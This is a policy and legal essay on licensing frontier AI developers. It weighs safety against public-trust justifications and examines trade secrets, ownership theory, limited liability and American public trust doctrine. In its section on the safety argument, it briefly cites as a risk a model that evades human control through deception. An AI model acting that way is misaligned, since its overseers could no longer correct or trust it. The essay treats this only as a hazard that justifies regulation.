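# Conditional licensing of frontier AI development and the public-trust argument for it

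## What would it mean to license frontier AI as a public trust?

Conditional licensing of frontier AI is a proposal to require companies to get official permission before building or releasing the most capable AI models. A license would last only while the company met stated conditions, and the authority that granted it could revoke it. Most advocates argue that the state should check these models first because a capable enough one could help someone make a weapon or break into critical computer systems. A less common argument is that the models draw so heavily on public data and public research that no company can treat them as wholly its own. On this view, a developer should control them as a trustee does, for the benefit of others and under an arrangement the public can end.

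### Frontier models and their weights

"Frontier AI" here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition, limited to highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. That white paper, by 24 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argues for regulation on the basis of harm, so the narrower definition suits it. It is too narrow here because a model can rest on public data without being dangerous, and the definition should not decide in advance whether the danger or the public data matters.

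The developer of such a model is the company that trains it and controls the result. According to Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, the work starts with thousands of specialised chips, which the developer owns or rents from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The model begins as a structure of random numbers. During training, software uses enormous quantities of text and other data to adjust those numbers until the model can write software or pass the bar exam. The final numbers are the model's weights.

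Training the most capable models already cost over a hundred million dollars in 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models. The result is a single computer file containing the model's weights, and obtaining that file is practically as good as having trained the model, although a thief would still need chips to run it. Controlling a frontier model therefore requires controlling the copies of its weights.

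Many developers keep a model's weights on servers they control and sell access to a service, which *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) compares to a small window into the full model. OpenAI, for example, let the public converse with GPT-4 but did not release its weights. Meta instead published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone could download and modify them. A developer can shut down its own service if an authority orders it to, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

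Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers use models in-house and give them to paid testers before any wide release, and that a developer might never release a model and instead use it to produce inventions or other intellectual property to sell. A rule that took effect only at public release would cover none of this use.

### What makes a rule a licence

If a town requires a licence to run a bar, the owner may not sell alcohol until an authority approves. Other kinds of rule, taken alone, would not let the town decide whether she may open. Disclosure would require her to post the strength of every drink, registration would require her to enter her name and address on a list, and auditing would require her to admit an inspector who checks the cellar against a written standard. Liability would require nothing beforehand but would let a customer who falls ill sue her for damages.

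The same range of tools exists for AI. Anderljung and colleagues discuss disclosure, audits and fines alongside licensing, and distinguish them by timing. A supervisor fines a developer after a breach, whereas a licensing authority can withhold permission before anyone is exposed to the product. Voluntary schemes differ more from licensing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify developers who choose to take part, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that stayed out of this scheme would forgo the protection but could carry on building, whereas one without a mandatory licence would have to stop.

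American drug law shows why it can matter whether safety is checked before or after a product is sold. In 1937 S. E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common strep medicine after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and *Certified Safe* recounts that more than a hundred people died before inspectors had recovered the remaining stock. Damages paid afterwards could not have reversed those deaths. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before they could sell it. It is unclear how far the comparison applies to AI, because a laboratory can test a drug for toxicity far more easily than it can test a general-purpose model for everything the model might do.

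A licence is *conditional* when it stays valid only while the holder meets stated terms. A bar's licence, for example, may require it to close at midnight and not serve children. A licence is *revocable* when the authority can withdraw it before it runs out. Revocation differs from expiry, which happens on a set date, and from suspension, which is temporary. It also differs from a fine, which a very rich company can treat as a cost of doing business, because losing permission ends the business, or at least the licensed part of it.

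Ordinary licences restrict what people can do with their property without changing who owns it. A bar owner who loses her licence still owns the building and the bottles. Similarly, a developer could own a model's weights outright and still need a licence to release the model. The claim that developers should hold frontier models under licence instead of owning them is stronger, because it concerns the terms on which they have the models in the first place. The idea of a public trust is meant to provide a justification for this claim that drug and alcohol licensing do not.

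### What "public trust" means

Under the American public trust doctrine, the state holds certain resources, such as navigable waters, for the public, and a legislature cannot transfer them to private parties free of that duty. AI Commons' *The Legal Argument*, an advocacy page with no legal authority, extends this reasoning to the accumulated knowledge on which companies train AI. Whether a court could accept this extension depends on what the doctrine covers.

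"Public trust" can also refer to a duty that a private firm takes on with its licence. Under a public trustee licence, a company may use some resource for profit on condition that it serves the public interest, as American broadcasters do with the airwaves. The firm owes this duty, which comes from the statute that created the licence. Congress might therefore impose trustee duties on AI developers by ordinary legislation even if every court held that the older doctrine does not apply to software.

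"Public trust" can also mean public confidence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM said that "society grants our license to operate" and that companies must build "the public trust", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. She wanted rules on particular uses of AI and opposed regulating the technology itself, so she is very unlikely to have meant a government licence or a legal trust. Confidence in AI companies is a subject for opinion research and is not discussed further here.

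### The public-trust argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument that developers rightly control frontier AI only as trustees has four premises.

1. Frontier models rest on public inputs: the digital commons, meaning the freely reachable body of online text, images and code that many people made, and research that the public paid for.
2. Inputs of this kind give the public a claim on the models that developers make from them.
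3. That claim limits the developer's control over the model.
4. A conditional, revocable licence is the right form for the limit to take.

The first premise is a question of fact and degree. Developers do train on public text, but they also spend heavily on chips, engineers and private data, and "rest on" could mean anything from "use" to "could not exist without".

Premise 2 infers an entitlement from a fact, and many people will reject that step. A novelist who learned her craft in a public library owes the library nothing when her book sells. A defender of the premise has to explain why training a model is different, perhaps because of its scale or because the model competes with the people whose work went into it. AI Commons appeals to unjust enrichment, the legal idea that a person should not keep a gain obtained unfairly at another's expense. It argues that developers gain from knowledge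 whose producers received nothing and never meaningfully consented.

Even if the public has a sound claim, it might be a claim only to money. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill under which the government would take a 50% share in leading AI companies and pay citizens an annual dividend, on the ground that AI models are built on collective human intelligence. Sanders accepts something very like premises 1 and 2 but concludes that the government should take shares. To reach premise 3, an advocate must explain why payment would not satisfy the public's claim.

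Premise 4 can also be challenged, because there are other ways to limit a developer's control, such as public ownership or a seat for the public on its board. Supporters of licensing have to show that a licence would work better than these alternatives or place less of a burden on the people who build the models. The argument depends on all four premises, so an objector has to refute only one.

### How the safety argument differs

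The safety argument for licensing starts from the claim that frontier AI could severely harm people who never agreed to the risk. Anderljung and colleagues give as examples a model that enables a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon, and a model that evades human control by deception. They give three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a deployed model is hard to keep from misuse, and models spread quickly once someone steals, leaks or copies them. On this argument, developers should need permission in advance because the harm could be so large and hard to reverse. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the systems of the day might burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

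The safety and public-trust arguments for licensing can apply to different models. Suppose a company trains a model entirely on data it bought or generated itself, using methods its own staff invented, and the model turns out to be very good at designing pathogens. The safety argument applies fully, but the public-trust argument does not apply because the model used no public inputs. If another company trains a model on the whole public web and the model is, as far as anyone can establish, harmless, only the public-trust argument applies. That argument also covers many small models, since they too are trained on public data, so an advocate who wants to license only frontier models needs a reason beyond the use of public inputs.

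The two arguments would also lead to different licence terms. A regulator worried about harm would require testing, protection against theft and accident reports, and would revoke the licence of a developer that failed to provide them. A regulator enforcing a trust might require affordable access or a share of the gains, and could revoke a developer's licence even if its model had never hurt anyone.

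The public-trust and safety arguments for licensing can conflict directly over whether to publish a model's weights. If a model belongs in some sense to the public, there is a case for releasing its weights, but a regulator should not allow this if the model is dangerous. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, written in reply to Anderljung and colleagues, warns that whoever controls a powerful and secret model could shape what people believe and how they act. A safety licence that kept the weights secret could make this concentration of private power worse.

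### Licensing in American politics since 2023

On April 19, 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, told a subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee that the country needed a licensing regime for AI models. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as saying that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world, including to our competitors". In *Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's overview of the testimony, Matheny (2023) gave as his reasons the threat of new cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defences, and the prospect that the models behind them would be stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

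Four weeks later, on May 16, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the proposal famous. When Senator John Kennedy asked for suggestions at a hearing, Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, one that could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported. Republican and Democratic senators, including Lindsey Graham and Cory Booker, backed a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that the plan wasn't ready.

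In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for legislation called the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Its principles included a licensing regime and transparency requirements for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, according to a summary in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a later Judiciary subcommittee hearing. The proposals that put licensing on the agenda were all versions of the safety argument, since Altman had spoken of safety standards, Matheny had spoken of security, and the framework tied licences to high risk.

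Congress was still debating mandatory federal rules at the end of 2026. By then, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, press reports had described a possible government clearance for certain models before release, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work but would license outside assessors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two lead sponsors was reworking it after Democrats won both chambers in November. The scope and timing of any new law were uncertain with a Republican still in the White House, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

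## What do developers own, and what justifies their ownership?

Supporters of the public-trust argument want developers to hold frontier models on terms short of ownership, but developers already own less than that demand suggests. They own their chips and buildings as ordinary property, but they control a model's weights mainly through secrecy and contracts with customers.

### What developers can stop others from doing

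Chips and data centres are the simplest case. A developer that buys them can keep out trespassers and sue anyone who takes or damages the equipment. A developer that rents computing from a cloud company has only a contractual right to use the machines for an agreed period. Neither developer can stop a rival from buying identical chips.

Developers rely chiefly on trade-secret law to protect model weights. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner can sue a person who obtains the secret by theft, bribery, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy, but not someone who works it out independently or by studying a lawfully obtained product (reverse engineering). A developer can therefore stop an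 engineer from leaving with the weights, but it cannot stop a competitor from training an equally good model from scratch. The weights lose this protection once the developer publishes them.

Trade-secret claims can also be hard to prove. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026 because xAI had not adequately tied OpenAI to the alleged theft, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. Lawyers told Law360 that companies bring such suits partly because AI has so little other legal protection (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*).

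Copyright would give developers more protection than trade secrecy, because they could sue people who copied the weights even after the secret was out, but they probably do not have it. The US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights by the middle of 2026. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives two main reasons to doubt that courts will. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the value of each weight. Copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation, and weights are numbers that make a machine work.

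A developer could reply that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of a program that a human wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. This answer may not be conclusive, because engineers do choose the data and the algorithms, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether those choices make them authors. A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, but it would have to show creative selection, and scraping everything available is not creative. The claim would also help the authors who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain their work.

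A patent would exclude even a rival who made the same invention independently. Chambers considers weights unlikely to qualify, because bare numbers fall outside the patentable categories. A developer can patent a specific improvement in how models work, but must disclose the method in enough detail for others to use it. Many developers therefore patent selected techniques and keep the rest secret. In Europe, too, a trained model does not fit copyright, patent or the special right in databases, according to Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), a French law firm's guide that recommends trade secrecy above all.

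Contracts fill some of these gaps. Major AI companies' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models, a practice called distillation. Tiwari (2026) points out in *Learning or Extraction?* that these terms bind only the customers who accepted them, so a competitor who buys the answers from a data broker may break no contract. The competitor may not have taken a secret either, because the developer sells the answers to the public. An American appeals court has ruled that using a bot to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website was improper, but Tiwari argues that the ruling does not by itself cover a paying customer who has express permission to query the model.

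McCabe (2026) objects in *Shadow Derivatives* that AI companies use contracts to get exclusive control over something copyright law leaves unowned by design. He wants courts to examine such terms closely before enforcing them. His objection weakens any claim that licensing would strip developers of a well-established property right in weights, since much of their control comes from terms they wrote themselves.

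Trade secrets, copyrights and patents let a developer stop others from using its work in certain ways. None of them gives the developer permission to run its model, just as a patent on a medicine does not exempt a drug company from needing approval to sell it.

### Ownership as a bundle of rights

A licence would restrict only some of an owner's entitlements. In the 1910s, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. The Ames Foundation at Harvard reproduces his table of them. In his terms, a developer has a *right* that others not steal its weights, because they have a duty not to. It has a *privilege* to run the model if it has no duty to refrain. It has a *power* to sell the weights if it can make someone else their owner, and an *immunity* if nobody can end its ownership without its consent.

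In a 1961 essay quoted in *Ownership and Possession*, the Oxford lawyer Tony Honoré listed eleven "standard incidents" of ownership common to most legal systems. They include the rights to possess, use and manage a thing, to take the income from it, and to its capital, which the Ames Foundation explains includes the right to destroy it. The table below applies the main incidents to model weights.

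| Incident | What a developer can do without a licensing law | What a licence could change |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Run the model for any lawful purpose | The developer may run it only while it meets the conditions |
| Management | Choose its customers and their terms | The authority may restrict who gets access |
| Exclusion | Keep others away from the weights | Usually nothing, though a public-trust licence might require access for some users |
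| Income | Keep the profits after tax | Nothing under a safety licence; a public-trust licence might claim a share |
| Sale | Sell or publish the weights | The authority may have to approve a buyer and may forbid publication |
| Destruction | Delete the weights | The developer may have to keep a copy for investigators |
| Absence of term | Keep all of this indefinitely | Permission ends on expiry or revocation |

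Philosophers disagree about which entitlements are essential to property, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* notes. A developer that loses its licence can still sue anyone who steals its weights, so it still owns them if exclusion is the core of ownership, but it owns very little if use matters more.

Another of Honoré's incidents, residuarity, separates an ordinary licence from a trust. When a lease ends, the tenant's rights return to the landlord as owner. If a developer owns its weights, it regains its freedom to use them when Congress repeals the licensing law, but if it holds them in trust, its rights return to the public when the licence ends. Under a trust, the state would have the power to end the developer's holding altogether, so the developer would lack Hohfeld's immunity. Constitutional law would determine whether the state owed compensation.

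No legal system gives owners absolute control, so nobody can fairly object that licensing would violate developers' absolute ownership. William Blackstone, the English jurist who called property an absolute right in 1765, still defined it as free use and disposal "without any control or diminution, save only by the laws" (reprinted in a FAMU Law course reader). Honoré treated limits as part of ownership itself, since his list includes a ban on harmful use and the liability to lose one's property to creditors. This doesn't make every limit fair. A licence that took away the rights to use a model, earn income from it and sell it would leave the developer able only to guard the file.

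### Labour and the claims of a maker

Even if the law protects model weights only weakly, developers might have a moral claim to stronger protection. John Locke gave the best-known argument for such a claim in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He reasoned that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so someone who mixes her labour with an unowned thing comes to own it, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". On this view, the people who turn raw text into a working model have earned ownership of it.

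Locke was thinking of things that nobody owned, such as acorns in a forest. Much of the text that developers use belongs to its authors, and courts are still deciding when training on it is lawful. Locke's proviso that enough be left for others is less of a problem for developers than for farmers. A farmer who fences a field leaves less land for others, whereas training on text leaves all of it available to the next developer. An author might object that the model competes with her for readers. That is a real loss, but people often lose business to better products without anyone having taken something from the common stock.

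Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends strong property rights, doubted that mixing one's labour with something is enough to explain owning it. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just loses the juice. Similarly, it's unclear why a few hundred engineers who add their work to the writing of millions should own the whole result. But the comparison is imperfect, because the developer claims only the model and leaves the web intact.

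Under Nozick's test, a person may come to own an unowned thing only if taking it leaves no one worse off than if it had stayed open to all. A researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals passes, even if he refuses to sell it, because others can still get the chemicals. A person who controls the only water hole in a desert fails and may not charge whatever he likes. A frontier developer resembles the researcher as long as others can train comparable models, but it would resemble the owner of the water hole if it bought nearly all the chips that training requires.

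Nozick's theory is hard to reconcile with a public-trust licence, because it gives members of the public no claim over a model that has not made them worse off. The theory leaves more room for a safety licence. Nozick wrote that owning a knife does not entitle anyone to leave it in another person's chest, and he would let a community ban some risky activities if it compensated those the ban disadvantaged.

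### When AI does more of the making

The labour argument for ownership also weakens as people do less of the work. Suppose a developer's current model designs its successor, writes the training code and chooses the data, and that successor does the same for the next model. If people own what they make because they made it, the developer's claim weakens with each generation, and at some point no human has contributed anything that would count as making. American copyright law already does not protect works without a human author.

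The usual reply is that directing and financing work can earn title to the product. Locke himself thought that he owned the turf his servant cut, and employers today own most of what their staff make. A farmer also owns her cow's calf, although she did very little to make it, but her claim rests on owning the cow. A developer that sets the goals and checks the results is still working, so a labour theory can support its claim. If it only pays for the electricity, its claim is like the farmer's and rests on owning the earlier model, so it has to justify that ownership first.

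If a developer had no claim to a model from having made it, the model would not therefore belong to the public, which did not make it either. It might belong to nobody, and then anyone who obtained a copy could use it. Supporters of the public-trust argument need a separate reason why the public has the better claim, and the public inputs to training are supposed to provide it.

### The cost of training

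A different defence of ownership rests on its consequences. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and much less to copy, so if competitors could copy them freely, few companies would pay to build the next one. A sponsor of a bipartisan bill against distillation made this argument to CyberScoop in October 2026, saying that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions an obvious retort, that developers trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. Developers may be hypocritical to object to copying, but copying could still reduce investment.

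The incentive argument justifies only as much protection as it takes to get models built. Developers seem willing to spend heavily with less than full ownership. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, according to an October 2026 essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams. It did so without any established copyright in its weights. But investors may be counting on Congress to strengthen protection, so the figure is only weak evidence that current protection is enough for them.

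Investors would worry more about losing the model itself. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, defends secure ownership on practical grounds, without claiming that developers have earned it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Under Bostrom's plan, companies would build AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares in those companies, and it would be made as hard as possible for any state to seize them. Powerful people would then have a personal interest in upholding the arrangement, and rival countries could share in the profits instead of resenting them. He offers the plan tentatively, as an option to compare with others.

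Under Bostrom's plan, the American government could still block unsafe products and halt development until a company met safety standards. A safety licence therefore fits his plan, but a public-trust licence that let the state take back the model would not, because he wants to remove the fear of that outcome.

### Limited liability as a public grant

The Common Dreams essay bases the state's authority on corporate law instead. Shareholders in a company can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does. The essay calls this limited liability a privilege granted by the state, and says the justification for it assumes that insurance, regulation or some other arrangement deals with the harm. Nobody can pay compensation for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, so the assumption fails for frontier AI. One could go further than the essay and conclude that conditions on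 a developer are not an intrusion, because the state is only setting terms for a privilege it granted.

The essay appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation near $2 trillion. The company's draft prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The essay calls on Congress to forbid any frontier developer to go public without a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment and insurance scaled to plausible harms, and the licensing authority could pause training regardless of the developer's computing contracts. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are already public, would also need a licence for their frontier work.

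The main objection is that limited liability is no longer a favour to particular companies. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures usually created companies one at a time and could ask for something in return, such as a bridge with a fixed toll. General incorporation laws replaced this practice, and now anyone who files the papers and pays a fee can form a company. A café owner has limited liability on the same terms as Anthropic, and it would be odd to say that she therefore runs her café by the public's permission. A developer has likewise made no special bargain that the state could now enforce.

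This objection defeats the idea that developers owe a particular debt, but not the idea that legislatures may set terms. A benefit can be open to all and still carry conditions, as a driving licence does. Frontier developers would warrant stricter conditions than cafés because they could cause greater harm, so the corporate-privilege argument depends on the safety argument. A billionaire who trained a dangerous model in her own name would have no limited liability to lose, yet the case for making her get a licence would be just as strong. The corporate-privilege argument also lends little support to a public trust, because limited liability protects shareholders and has no bearing on who made the training data. If Congress abolished limited liability, shareholders would face larger claims, but the company would still own its weights.

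## Does the legal doctrine of public trust reach AI models?

American courts would probably not find that the public trust doctrine already covers AI models. They developed the doctrine for waters and shores that states held before companies sought to use them, and no state has ever held a developer's model weights. A legislature could create a similar trust by statute, but it would have to defend it on its merits rather than as an application of existing law.

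### The harbour that Illinois took back

In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad the bed of Lake Michigan for a mile out from its tracks at Chicago. The grant covered more than a thousand acres, over three times the area of the city's outer harbour. The bill originally granted the land to the city, but legislators changed the recipient before passing it. In 1873 the legislature repealed the grant, and the railroad argued that the land was already its property.

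The state won *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892) in the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that a state holds the bed of navigable water in trust, unlike land it means to sell, so that people can sail, trade and fish on the water above. It may grant parcels for wharves and piers, which help shipping, or parcels whose loss does the public no substantial harm, but it may not hand over a whole harbour. Field called any such grant "necessarily revocable", though he thought the state might owe something for improvements made under it. The railroad lost its claim to the open lakebed but kept the tracks and breakwater it had already built.

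The Court decided *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* by four votes to three. Two justices did not sit, one of whom owned shares in the railroad. Field, writing for the majority, admitted that he could cite no earlier case striking down a grant of this kind. Shiras wrote for the dissenters that a state may grant its lakebeds as freely as its other public lands. The Cato Institute's brief in *PPL Montana v. Montana* also objects that the English Crown was always free to sell its submerged land as long as the public could still sail, trade and fish above it. If so, the public has a right to use the water, but the state has no special duty to keep the land.

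### From harbours to water rights

Joseph Sax, a law professor, revived the public trust doctrine in 1970 with an article on natural resource law. According to Huq's *The Public Trust in Data* (2021), scholars credit Sax with turning a rule about tidal land and navigable water into a general way for courts to check how officials treat shared resources. Sax wrote that the doctrine had "no intrinsic content" and was a name courts gave to their worries about failures of democracy. Environmental lawyers soon used the doctrine in many new settings.

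Sax's reading is the most helpful for people who want to extend the doctrine to AI, because it does not tie the doctrine to water. But if the doctrine has no content of its own, it can't establish that the public has a claim on AI models, so someone has to show that before applying the doctrine.

The revived doctrine's best-known success was at Mono Lake, a salt lake near Yosemite. In 1940 California's water authority gave Los Angeles a permit to take nearly all the water from four of the five streams that feed the lake. Local people protested that the lake would fall, but the authority thought the law left it no choice, because household use ranked above every other use. By 1979 the lake had dropped 43 feet and shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60. One of its islands had joined the mainland, so coyotes could reach the gulls' nests there.

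Conservationists sued, and the California Supreme Court held in *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983) that Los Angeles had no permanent right to take water in a way that harmed Mono Lake, even though the city had relied on its permit for four decades and built two aqueducts. The court did not order the city to stop. It accepted that much of California depends on moving water from one place to another, and that the state may sometimes have to allow harm to a lake. But the state must first consider the harm and avoid it where feasible, which nobody had done in 1940. *The Mono Lake Problem And The Public Trust Solution* calls the result a dramatic change in the state's water policy. The state could now cut back a long-settled water right if it found that the diversions were damaging the lake.

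The doctrine differs from state to state, as a dispute over Montana's rivers showed. PPL Montana, a power company, ran hydroelectric dams on three rivers and paid the federal government rent for the riverbeds. In 2003 parents of Montana schoolchildren sued, arguing that the dams stood on state land, and the state joined them to demand rent, according to JD Supra's *River Segment Must Be Navigable in Fact*. Montana owned a stretch of riverbed only if boats could have carried trade along it when Montana became a state in 1889. In *PPL Montana, LLC v. Montana* (2012), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the Montana courts had misapplied this test. A 17-mile stretch of waterfalls plainly failed it, so the state had never owned the riverbed there and had nothing to revoke.

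Montana had also warned that losing the riverbeds would undermine the public trust. The justices answered that the doctrine "remains a matter of state law", and that each state decides how far it extends over the waters within its borders. In *Alec L. v. Jackson* (2012), a federal court in Washington relied on this answer to reject a claim by children that the federal government held the atmosphere in trust and must limit greenhouse gases. *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine* disputes that reading of the Montana decision. Huq notes that a federal court in Oregon accepted a similar claim in 2016, but an appeals court later reversed the decision on other grounds.

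Anyone who wanted a court to find a public trust in AI would therefore do best to start in a state court, though a win there would not bind the other forty-nine states or Congress.

### Weights, data and chips

In these cases a public trust has five elements: a resource, a state that holds it as trustee, a public that benefits, limits on how the state may dispose of it, and a court that can enforce those limits. A frontier model depends on weights, training data and computing capacity, which all fit these elements badly.

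State courts have extended the public trust doctrine from oysters and harbours to beaches, groundwater and, in Pennsylvania, the air. Many people used these resources in common before companies took an interest in them, and they are hard to divide into private shares. The public web is the closest match in AI, because millions of people made it and most of its value for training comes from the whole collection rather than individual pages. Computing capacity can run short, as water can, but it is a weaker match because chips are manufactured goods that companies buy individually.

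Weights have never been open to common use, and the law may well treat them as something a person can possess. The law professor James Grimmelmann and a co-author argue that a person possesses data by controlling at least one copy, as he explains on his blog, The Laboratorium (2022). On this view, the developer of a frontier model would possess its weights because it controls them.

The harbour and lake cases both distinguished the resource from what the user had built on it. Field thought Illinois might have to pay for the railroad's improvements, and the California Supreme Court said that people who build on trust land can have a vested right in what they build. If the public web is like the lakebed, a model trained on it is more like a pier built on it. Under the doctrine, the developer would then have a strong claim to the weights, even if all the training data were public property.

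Illinois could take back the lakebed because it had owned the lakebed and given it away. No government gave developers their model weights, so there is no grant to revoke. A government could build its own data centre, but owning something doesn't make it a public trust. Field quoted another judge who contrasted New Jersey's riverbeds with its state house in Trenton, which the state owned much as a private person would, and a public data centre looks more like the state house.

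**The public as beneficiary.** A state holds its lakes for its own people, but people all over the world wrote the text on which developers train AI models. A court in one state would have to explain why its residents should benefit from writing done in Lagos or Seoul. This element otherwise looks easy to meet, since almost anyone could benefit from a good model.

**Limits on disposal.** A trust can limit what a state does with a resource only if the resource has some purpose to protect. For lakes, courts first protected navigation, commerce and fishing, and later added scenery and wildlife. In the Mono Lake case, California's attorney general argued that any public use should count. The California Supreme Court rejected this because a trust that allowed every use would not restrict the state. It added that a state could not grant tidelands free of the trust just because the grant would raise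 tax revenue. The purpose of model weights is much harder to identify, since one judge might choose wide access and another safety.

The purpose of a trust also limits what it covers. The doctrine protected the lake from Los Angeles's water diversions but gave the public no share in the electricity the city generated from the water, and nobody in the case suggested that the electricity belonged to the public. A trust over the public web might therefore forbid training that damaged the web, for example by driving writers to stop publishing, without giving the public any claim on the resulting model.

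Courts could order a developer to stop running a model or to delete it. The order would work as long as the developer controlled every copy, but it would do little once the weights were public. *In trust, data*, an essay on private trusts, describes a stronger remedy, in which people who put their data in trust could reclaim whatever others derived from it without authority. If a model counts as something derived from data, such a trust might reach the weights, but only for data put in trust before training began.

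### Huq's trust for personal data

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes a detailed case for extending the doctrine to personal data, such as the location records that phones produce. His concern is not AI models. He first argues that nobody owns these data. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that copyright did not cover the names and numbers in a telephone directory because they were facts. A state that declared a public trust in such facts would therefore take nothing from an earlier owner.

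He then compares personal data with the resources that courts already protect. One person's location record is worth little, but millions of records together can predict traffic or sales, just as a lake is worth more whole than in slices. Millions of people produced the data, so by Locke's reasoning they should own the data jointly. Data also last for generations, and everyone could benefit from them. A few well-organised companies take most of the gains, and the public can't easily bargain with them. Field's Court saw a similar danger when a railroad acquired a harbour.

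Unlike water, data do not run out. A company that copies a location record leaves the original intact, so it is not obvious what a trustee would conserve. Huq replies that courts protect a resource for fear that purely private use will spoil it, and that data can be spoiled in this sense too. The harm is to the society around the data, through greater inequality and weaker democracy.

This reply applies too broadly. Television and banking can also make a society less equal or less democratic, and nobody infers that the state holds them in trust. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the Mono Lake decision, which tied the purposes of a trust to the resource itself.

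Huq's proposed institution is more persuasive than the analogy. A state or city would pass a law declaring a trust over certain data, probably starting with location records. The state would hold legal title, and the public, as beneficial owner, would be entitled to the benefit. Companies would keep the data on their own servers and could still use them commercially on the trust's terms. Barcelona has taken a step in this direction by requiring its bike-share operator to give its data to the city.

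The law creating the trust would list permitted and forbidden uses of the data. It might forbid companies from training facial-recognition software on street images, or require them to help health authorities find disease outbreaks. It could also require them to give up a share of their profits, to be spent on residents. A public official, such as the attorney general, would act as data trustee. She could demand that a company explain how it used the data, ask a court to stop a misuse, or take the data back. In an extreme case, she could seek to dissolve the company.

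Such a trust could make a government dangerously powerful, so Huq includes several protections. The state would own the data without having a copy or any right to browse them. Officials who did see the data would be bound by confidentiality rules like those for tax records. The trustee could act against government agencies as well as companies, private citizens could sue, and judges would closely review the reasons for letting a company use the data.

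Separating ownership from custody would suit frontier models well. A state could hold legal title to the weights while they stayed on the developer's servers, which would create no new copies to steal. But Huq's protections mainly stop officials from snooping, and a government could abuse a language model without seeing its weights. He would let the trust require a social network to show that it did not help spread false political information. A trustee with the same power over a chatbot could influence what it told millions of people about the government.

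The argument that nobody loses property also fails for AI. Telephone numbers have no owner, but novels and news articles usually do, and developers hold their model weights as trade secrets. A state that declared a trust over those works or weights would be taking property from its owners and might have to compensate them.

### Mirasola's trust beyond national borders

If the public that contributed to AI is the whole world, a city's trust may be too small. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (Mirasola, 2024) extends the doctrine to places that belong to no country, such as the deep seabed and the moon. A 1982 treaty on the law of the sea calls the minerals of the deep seabed "the common heritage of mankind". Governments have disagreed for decades about what the phrase requires, including whether mining must particularly benefit poorer countries. Mirasola suggests governments borrow the structure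 of a public trust and work out the details separately for each resource.

His framework has four parts. Governments would decide:

1. what the trust covers, which lawyers call the *res*;
2. who benefits from it;
3. who looks after it, and by what means;
4. how the beneficiaries can enforce the trust if the trustee fails them.

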